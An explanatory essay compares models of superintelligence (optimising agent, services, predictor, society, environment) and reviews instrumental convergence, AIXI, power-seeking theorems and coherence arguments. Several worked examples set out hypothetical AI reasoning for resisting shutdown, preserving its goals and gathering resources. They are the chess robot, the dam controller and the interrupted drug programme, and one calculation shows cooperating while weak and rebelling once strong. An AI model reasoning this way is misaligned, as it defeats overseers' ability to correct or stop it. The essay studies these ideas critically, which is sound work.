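# Is a Superintelligence an Optimising Agent or Another Kind of System?

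## What is being modelled, and what are the candidate models?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever its internal form. No one has built one yet, so people who study superintelligence rely on simplified models of what it would be and how it would behave. The most common model is an agent that pursues a goal as effectively as it can. Most of the well-known arguments about the danger of superintelligence assume this model. Several writers think it is the wrong model, or at best one among others.

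The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and leaves open how it is built. A digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue could all qualify. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* likewise calls the definition "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented" (quoted in *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller, 2025).

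Bostrom did require a superintelligence to be an "intellect", though, and in 1998 he ruled out companies and the scientific community. These groups can do things no individual can, but they perform worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since set a higher bar and dropped that restriction. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term "superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything. For example, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and the researchers set the bar high partly to avoid having to decide where an individual ends and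 a collective begins.

Their measure is less neutral than their definition. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a reference point, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Anyone who scores a system this way must first treat it as something that receives observations and chooses actions. The top scorer, an uncomputable ideal called AIXI, is therefore an agent by construction. But a high score does not imply that a system will behave like an agent when people use it.

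### Three questions in a two-room flat

A robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room flat illustrates most of the vocabulary. If the robot has a map, predicts the result of each available move, and chooses a move on that basis, it is an agent, meaning a system that selects actions according to their expected effects on the world. Its environment is everything it acts on and senses (the rooms, the dirt, the doors) and the rules by which these change. Its policy is the complete rule that links what it has sensed to what it does next. Its goal is to have both floors clean.

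A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The robot's might give 2 to two clean rooms, 1 to one and 0 to none. The numbers matter when the battery is low and the robot must choose between one clean room for certain and a 40% chance of two, with nothing if it fails. The gamble is worth 0.8 on average and the certain room is worth 1, so the robot chooses the certain room. An optimising agent always chooses whatever best promotes a fixed goal or utility function.

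A second robot has no map and makes no forecasts. It contains two instructions: if the floor here is dirty, clean it; if not, go to the other room. On an ordinary day the two robots do exactly the same thing.

People who ask whether a superintelligence would "really" be an agent tend to conflate separate questions. One is what mechanism the system contains. The map-reading robot contains forecasts and a ranking of outcomes, while the robot with two instructions contains neither. Another is which description best predicts the system's behaviour. An observer can usually predict what either robot will do by assuming that it is trying to keep the floors clean, even though the second robot represents no goal. That assumption fails for the second robot when somebody shuts the door between the rooms. The map-reading robot takes the long way round through the hall, but the second robot pushes at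 the door until its battery dies. Goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal explains and predicts what a system does, can therefore be high in familiar conditions and drop sharply in new ones.

The remaining question is which kind of system people will build, and we can't answer it by examining the robots' internal workings or watching how they behave in the flat. A manufacturer may sell only the two-instruction robot because it is cheap, or only the one with the map because customers keep closing doors.

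### The systems that exist now

Developers make current AI models in stages. First they train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of those numbers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring kinds of output more likely.

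In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) warned against mistaking the score for the finished system's goal. Rewards shape what a system learns but play no part when it later performs, and each released version can be a fixed piece of software. He thought the standard definitions of superintelligence blur this distinction between learning and performing. We call a child intelligent for how fast she learns and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. These abilities go together in people but can be separate in software.

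To run a model as an agent, developers put it in a loop. A program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model produces text that requests an action, such as searching the web or running code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Developers can also use the same model without the loop, to answer a single question.

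All three questions are open for these systems. Knowing that a network was trained on prediction and then on scores does not tell us what it computes inside. A model run in a loop often looks thoroughly goal-directed in its behaviour. People are also building several kinds of system. A model that translates a paragraph does one small task and stops. At the other end, Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

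### How the agent became the default

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good worried whether the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a single machine with purposes of its own but, as Drexler observes, later writers widely assumed one, in the form of a particular system that rewrites itself and acts on the world.

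Two writers developed that assumption into a theory in 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated designing a safe AI as choosing a powerful optimisation process with the right target. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will share certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them.

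Omohundro's best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also copies itself onto other machines and takes resources. Omohundro said he did not care whether engineers built the robot from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

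That indifference to mechanism makes the argument very general, but it also limits what the argument can show. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal, so he assumes that a superintelligence would have a goal and cannot show that it would. He also moves between two of the questions above. The theorem he relies on concerns agents that behave *as if* they maximise a utility function, which is a matter of description. By the end of the talk he expects systems to hold an explicit utility function and guard it, which is a claim about mechanism. He connects the two by arguing that a system able to modify itself has reason to make its goals clear to its future versions, but this applies only to systems that already have goals and some power to rewrite themselves.

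Bostrom's 2014 book allowed for other forms. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Grace (2014) sets out Bostrom's four types, or "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals, like a route planner that lists the options and leaves the driver to choose.

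Bostrom thought the types could ultimately achieve much the same things, since each could more or less do the work of the others. They differ in how people would keep control of them, but he found it less obvious than it looks which types are safer. For example, an oracle that works perfectly could still be misused by whoever asks the questions.

Grace suggested that the types vary along two scales, how far a system acts on preferences and how far humans keep a say in what it does. A system can run with little human say and still not act on preferences. She imagined a machine that reads scientific papers and writes good popular books all day without supervision, while aiming at no particular result in the world. Her summary also reproduces an older objection from Yudkowsky, who held that even an oracle needs goals, because it must decide what to find out and which lines of thought to follow.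 He may be right about the mechanism, but a goal of finding the answer is very different from a goal about what happens after somebody reads it, and much of the later dispute is about whether the narrower goal stays narrow.

Drexler's 2019 report was a more thorough challenge. He argued that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker, and that writers who apply it to AI assume without noticing that intelligence must fill a "mind-shaped slot". He proposed instead that general intelligence could come from a growing set of services, with agents among the products they might supply. He acknowledged that this proposal both describes how engineers already work and recommends that they continue. He and Omohundro disagree less than they first appear to, because Omohundro could be right about what a powerful goal-seeker does even if Drexler is right that nobody needs to build one.

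### Five candidates and a year of drug research

Five models now compete, and each is a candidate answer to at least one of the three questions.

- An optimising agent has a fixed goal or utility function and chooses whatever action best promotes it.
- In the AI services model, superintelligence is a growing set of systems that perform bounded tasks, including the task of developing new AI. A bounded task has limits on its scope, time and resources, and the system stops when it is done.
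- A predictor estimates what comes next, in a text or in the world. It can produce the words of a character with goals while having none itself.
- A society is made up of many AI agents that trade, compete and cooperate. Its abilities belong to the collective, and no single goal need govern it.
- An environment is a setting in which people and machines act, closer to a market or a city's infrastructure than to anyone in it.

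Suppose a company gives a superintelligence laboratories, a budget and one year to find a treatment for a cancer. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an earlier version of this example, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

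Drexler answered by looking at the work medical research involves. People develop techniques, run experiments, model cells, review rival proposals, allocate funding and treat patients, and regulators and legislatures oversee all of it. He found it hard to imagine developers handing this to one system as a single task. Different systems would do different jobs, and humans would approve the trials because the law requires it and approval is part of the work.

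A useful drug at the end of the year would fit all five pictures, so it would give us little help in choosing between them. An interruption would be a better test. Suppose that in the eighth month, with a promising compound half tested, the company orders everything to stop.

If the system is an optimising agent whose goal is the cure, stopping would work against that goal, so the agent model predicts that it will try to prevent or evade the order to stop, as in the chess robot example. The services model predicts no resistance from the systems themselves, because the current tasks end, nobody orders new ones, and no component has the goal of finishing the drug.

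A predictor's behaviour depends entirely on the text so far. It may continue text that reads like a driven scientist's diary with a plea for more time, but will probably continue text that reads like an obedient assistant's log with a shutdown report. Small changes in wording should therefore produce large changes in behaviour, which we would not expect under either the agent model or the services model.

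If the superintelligence is a society, some members would halt while others, with money or commitments from elsewhere, would carry on. The outcome would depend on who can enforce the order to halt against whom. If the superintelligence is an environment, the machines may stop at once, and the trouble would come from people, because hospitals, suppliers and staff have arranged their work around the programme and cannot do without it.

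These predictions assume pure types, but a real research programme could mix them, for example by using an optimising agent as one service among hundreds. The shutdown test can also mislead, because an optimising agent would have good reason to stop when told if it expected resistance to fail, or expected to be running again within a week. Shutting down without resistance therefore counts against the optimising-agent model only if the system had a real chance of preventing the shutdown.

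## What does the optimising-agent model say?

The optimising-agent model includes a rule for choosing that works for any goal. It also includes predictions about what agents that follow the rule will do, even when nobody knows their goals. The rule is simple, and most of the argument is about the predictions.

### The rule

An optimising agent works out how likely each outcome is under each action open to it. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

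EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means "add up over all outcomes".

Suppose the cancer programme can take only one of two compounds into trials. The system in charge assigns a utility of 10 to a cure, 4 to a drug that adds a few years of life, and 0 to a failure. Compound A has a 30% chance of being a cure and a 20% chance of adding a few years. Compound B has a 10% chance of being a cure and an 80% chance of adding a few years. A's expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8, and B's is 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The system chooses B, although A is three times as likely to be a cure. If it valued the extra years at 3 instead of 4, the totals would be 3.6 and 3.4, and it would choose A. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well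 as their order, as it did with the robot vacuum cleaner's low battery.

The rule allows U to reward anything. Whether a highly capable system must follow the rule is a separate dispute, about the axioms of rational preference and the sure losses ("money pumps") that agents risk by violating them.

### An intelligence score and its top scorer

The probabilities were given in the cancer example, but a system in an unfamiliar world has to learn them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, designed their score for that problem. In their set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, and "zero" and "two" are each right a quarter of the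 time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will learn this after enough tosses.

The score adds up an agent's performance over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which is simply a rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. Σ runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
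- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
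- Υ (upsilon) is the score.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess. Agents that plan ahead score higher. In Legg and Hutter's example, going down a playground slide gives sixteen times as much reward as resting at the bottom, but the agent must first climb up, which gives no reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, so it misses the larger reward.

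The top scorer is AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, set out. At step *k* its action is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

This is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be running the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. For each possible future, the last Σ adds up the weights of all the programs that fit both that future and the past. The total is that future's probability relative to the others. The bracket contains the rewards *r* that the agent would collect in that future, from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. The alternating max and Σ are worked out backwards from the last step. Each Σ averages over what the agent might receive next, and each max means that the agent then takes its best action. The "arg max" picks out the action that starts the best plan. AIXI is thus the expected-utility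 rule with reward in place of utility and with probabilities that favour simple explanations.

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. An intelligent player will have spotted the pattern, so they say "Yes" and die, while a less intelligent player who missed it might survive.

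Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's first place partly reflects how the score was designed.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it relies on finding the shortest program that describes something. That requires knowing which candidate programs will ever finish, and no general method can determine this. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this limit, known as the halting problem. Even if the lengths of these shortest programs were known, averaging over every possible future would be far too slow. Hutter also designed a version with limits on program length and computing time, and argued that it beats any other agent under the same limits. But in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he called AIXI itself more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

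### What an upper limit is good for

In a 2026 report on where AI is heading, Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. One is to extrapolate from today's systems, but superintelligence may turn out to be very different from the extrapolation. The other is to work down from a theoretical maximum, and they use AIXI because it is the best-understood maximum available. Researchers have also found computable approximations to AIXI that keep improving with more computing power. This suggests a continuous scale of intelligence with no natural stopping place at the human level, although the brute-force approximations need rapidly growing resources for each equal improvement.

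AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable environments, so no superintelligence can learn from less data on average across those environments. A specialised system can still do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with the whole method of training a language model, not the finished model. They liken the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a design for a modern engine.

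We can infer even less from the maximum score about the goals of lower-scoring systems, because the score measures what a system can do, not how people will use it.

AIXI also considers only computable worlds, and since it is not itself computable, it can't represent itself as part of the world or represent someone unplugging its hardware. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this. The original AIXI, however, is a poor guide to self-preservation, which is one of the behaviours that most worries people about optimising agents, and that worry comes from a different source.

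### Any goal, similar means

The usual argument starts with two theses that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and still want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

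Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very alien intelligence might never form them. Bostrom allows small exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself, which may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each goal is or how easily engineers could install it.

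If goals can vary this much, predicting a superintelligence looks hopeless. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a way out, because many different final goals give reasons for the same means. Omohundro had made the case in 2008 with his "basic drives", and Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word. People do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because it saves trouble, whatever else they want from life. The argument runs roughly like this:

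1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. For most such goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it is still running, still has the same goal, and has more intelligence, better technology and more resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice this.
4. It will therefore pursue these things, unless they cost it more than they are worth.

A hypothetical system controls the gates of a dam above an empty valley. Its goal could be either to flood the valley or to keep it dry. Its operators want to switch it off and decide the valley's future themselves, and the system estimates that they are equally likely to choose either outcome. If the system stays on, it has a 90% chance of achieving its goal, whichever of the two it has.

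If the agent's goal is a flooded valley, with a flooded valley worth 1 and a dry one worth 0, then staying on is worth 0.9 and being switched off is worth 0.5. If the goal is reversed, so that a dry valley is worth 1 and a flooded one 0, the values of staying on and being switched off don't change. The two versions of the agent would disagree about every later movement of the gates, but both prefer to stay on, which keeps the choice open, and each would accept any loss of value below 0.4 to do so.

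The two versions agree on resisting shutdown only if the operators are unpredictable. An agent has little reason to survive if the people who replace it will do what it wants anyway. If the system is 95% sure that the operators will flood the valley, the version that wants a flood would rather be switched off, because staying on gives it only a 90% chance of a flood. The version that wants a dry valley has more reason to resist than before.

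Bostrom himself gives exceptions. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. Greater intelligence is not always worth having. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself to a rock.

Critics concentrate on the move from step 2 to step 4. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same point with an example from his own life. Being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, but he is not going to try to become one, because he would rather have the time. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds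 an earlier gap, since the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

### Counting goals

Whether the argument works for "most" goals depends on how we count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states, and count how many shuffles make a given action the best one.

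Suppose that an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is "off", which it can't leave. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in a quarter of them, and in the other three quarters the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. The original theorem guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown is best in at least half of the cases. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved the figure of three quarters for a small example of this kind. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of different end states, perhaps one reward function in a million favours dying at once.

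Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could get from a given state if it acted optimally, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3.

These theorems assume that the world is finite, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues point out that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligent agent will seek power. They also found a case in which the route to a position with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the best route for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions.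 The shuffling also treats every arrangement of rewards alike, whereas developers try to choose a good one.

Gallow counts possible goals differently from Turner and colleagues and gets a weaker result. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. For example, she might want to calculate digits of pi and resent any time spent seizing resources. Turner and colleagues leave out such preferences, because in their model a state has the same reward however the agent reached it.

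For a single decision, Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse, because every set of desires that favours A has an equally likely mirror image that favours B. With three or more options, there is a slight bias towards actions that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the chances that Sia prefers each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. When Sia makes a series of decisions, he also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that leave her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

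In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to recover what is right in the original thesis. He considers a random agent, meaning an expected-utility maximiser whose goals we know nothing about, except that it is not indifferent to everything. He describes a position by the lotteries an agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and would accept some risk to get it.

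In real choices, gaining some possibilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves even odds between the other two. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 60% and leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance is 80%. But an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 60% rather than 50%. So we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants.

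Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. For an agent among rivals of similar strength, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things it wants, so the thesis may be of little use in predicting what it will do. He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. For example, in a group of friends who would all defer to whoever suggests a pizza topping, everyone has complete power over the topping.

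All of this work assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, but we do know something about the goals of systems that people train. Gallow observes that a system trained for a task is probably more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. The theorems give us a reason to expect some tendency to keep options open, but its strength in a real system depends on how training affects the system's goals. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

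### What the model predicts

With those qualifications, the model predicts that a capable agent with a long-range goal will try to avoid being shut down, try to keep people from changing its goal, and gather resources beyond its immediate needs. It also predicts that while the agent is weak, it will behave well if good behaviour serves its goal better than open conflict.

Bostrom argues that an optimising agent might never stop gathering resources. Even an agent that cared only about a small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend that region or to calculate better plans for it. If technology keeps reducing the resources needed to expand, even a tiny benefit can justify expanding further.

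The same calculation can lead an agent to behave well while it is weak. Suppose an agent expects to get 60% of what it wants by cooperating, whereas rebelling would get it everything if it won and nothing if it lost. With a 5% chance of winning, rebellion is worth only 5% of what it wants, so the agent cooperates. Once its chance of winning passes 60%, it rebels, although its goal has not changed. Bostrom therefore warns against treating good conduct as a guarantee when it is only a means to something else. For the same reason, a weak agent's orderly shutdown is little evidence of how it would behave if it were stronger.

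The prediction about goals is the most disputed of the four. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. One reply, quoted in an online post about the paper, is that AIs will plausibly judge the future by their present values. Such an agent would count a later change in its goals as a loss now. The bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow describes also supports Bostrom here. If Gallow and Bostrom are right, a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it, will not arise by default.

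### One goal or many?

The best-known recent defence of the model's warnings is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Soares, who add an argument about training. Developers grow neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so nobody directly chooses what a network ends up pursuing. Training on hard tasks favours systems that keep going and find ways around obstacles, as something that wants to succeed would. What these systems pursue may be only loosely connected to what the developers intended. Similarly, evolution gave us appetites that helped us survive, and we invented calorie-free sweeteners to satisfy them. A superintelligence with strange preferences would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would be able to take them.

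In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says this line of argument rests on a fallacy. The agent it describes has one rigid, overriding goal and an intelligence flexible enough to cope with anything, and he doubts that the two can go together. Animals and people have many values, which often conflict, as hunger and fear can. Each value keeps the others from going to extremes. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is a source of intelligence because it directs attention to what matters in the current situation.

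Heylighen's second objection is that an optimiser would have too many options to evaluate. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far more than any computer could check. A goal like "remove every obstacle" leaves even more to evaluate, since the obstacles to making paperclips include termites, sunspots and rust. Language models avoid the problem by going straight to plausible continuations. They learned what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values, so Heylighen denies that orthogonality applies to them. He thinks they would never suggest turning a paperclip factory on human flesh.

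The computational objection is strong against AIXI, which would have to consider every possibility, but much weaker against an approximate optimiser. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. Similarly, an agent can notice that somebody is about to switch it off without having a complete list of obstacles.

Defenders of the model can also accept that an agent will have many goals. A utility function can give weight to hundreds of things, and the argument requires only one of them to be open-ended, so that more resources always bring a little more of it. People have many conflicting values, yet most still avoid danger and want more money.

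Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made 32, so it keeps gathering resources to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no other goal to use the resources for.

His example assumes that extra checking sacrifices nothing the agent values. Suppose the agent also wants to save electricity, and values the electricity used by one more check a millionth as much as the paperclips. It stops checking once the chance of a miscount falls below one in a million. Gallow has a similar case, in which Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any time she spent hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

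The strongest form of Heylighen's objection is that the number of goals a system has matters less than whether it also cares about how it pursues them, including the time and energy it uses and the harm it does to other people. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when power would serve its other goals, but he adds that an agent we know nothing about is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Training on human writing may make aversion more likely, as Heylighen expects. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, nobody yet knows how to give a network a chosen aversion and be sure that it will last.

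## Must a highly capable system act like a utility maximiser?

The predictions about shutdown, resources and goals all concern agents that follow the expected-utility rule. A superintelligence that didn't follow the rule might not behave in any of the predicted ways. Some writers reply that any sufficiently capable system would have to act as if it followed the rule, because otherwise it would keep giving up things it valued and getting nothing in return. If they are right, designers can't build a superintelligence without a utility function, though they can choose which one it has.

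### Where the numbers come from

The argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about an agent's preferences between lotteries, including "lotteries" in which one outcome is certain. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
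- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B if the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B if the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

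In this debate, an agent is "coherent" if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent is coherent exactly when we can assign it a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The cancer programme shows where the numbers come from. Let a cure be worth 1 and a failure 0. To find the value of a drug that adds a few years of life, we ask what chance of a cure, with failure otherwise, the system would accept in place of the drug. Continuity guarantees that some chance is high enough. If the system's break-even point is 40%, the drug has a utility of 0.4. Independence then lets us replace the drug with that gamble wherever it appears. Compound B is as good as a 42% chance of a cure (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) and compound A as good as a 38% chance (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4), so the system again chooses B.

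The utilities summarise preferences the agent already has, so a coherent agent doesn't need to calculate anything or contain any numbers. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent can prefer, so a coherent agent could even care about the exact order in which it moves its arms.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument that a capable agent would satisfy the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss. The research group AI Impacts gives an example in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays a dollar to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the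 apple it started with and three dollars less, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost $300.

No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

An agent that breaks the independence axiom can also lose money. Suppose it prefers a certain $100 to a 90% chance of $120, but prefers a 9% chance of $120 to a 10% chance of $100. Many people have preferences like these, a pattern that economists call the Allais paradox. The agent enters a game in which it has a 10% chance of reaching the final round. A switch determines whether the prize in that round is a certain $100, the initial setting, or a 90% chance of $120. Before the game, the agent compares a 10% chance of $100 with a 9% chance of $120, so it pays a cent to flip the switch. If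 it reaches the final round, it compares a certain $100 with a 90% chance of $120, so it pays another cent to flip the switch back. Whether or not it reaches the final round, it would have been better off leaving the switch alone. An agent that foresaw the second flip could avoid the loss by not making the first.

Yudkowsky built a general argument on cases like these in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It uses the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. We can set the argument out in three steps:

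1. If no consistent utilities and probabilities fit a system's choices, it will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. A sufficiently capable system won't follow dominated strategies, because its designers, its training or the system itself will have corrected them.
3. We will therefore be able to describe a sufficiently capable system as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky supported step 1 by pointing out that many different theorems lead to expected utility, like "multiple spotlights" on the same structure. Step 2 is somewhat intuitive, because if a person could notice a superintelligence paying to end up back where it started, the superintelligence could presumably notice it too.

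Many people went further and concluded that a superintelligence would pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and so would gather resources and resist being switched off.

### A utility function for everything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to that further step with the example of a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator controls its motors. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does after each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else it might have done. The robot always gets the maximum score, so it perfectly maximises expected utility. Yet it won't gather spare parts or guard its power supply so that it can keep twitching. If it breaks down, the function that fits its behaviour gives the top score to a history in which it breaks down.

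Likewise, the fruit trader might just enjoy a round of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the more familiar case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted a trip to Paris.

The trick depends on what we count as an outcome. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, and the trader cares only about fruit and money, having the same apple and three dollars less is a loss. If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour can be the best possible. The axioms apply equally well to both kinds of outcome. Snapshots also can't capture many ordinary goals. For example, a pianist who wants to play a sonata would not be satisfied with playing only the last chord and falsely remembering the rest.

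Shah thinks people probably will build systems that pursue goals, but he denies that the theorem shows this. He asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI could foresee the result of everything it did. Most of the axioms are about gambles, so in that world they would require only that the AI rank outcomes consistently. A superintelligence with a harmful goal would be as dangerous there as here, but nobody would try to deduce the danger from the consistency of its ranking.

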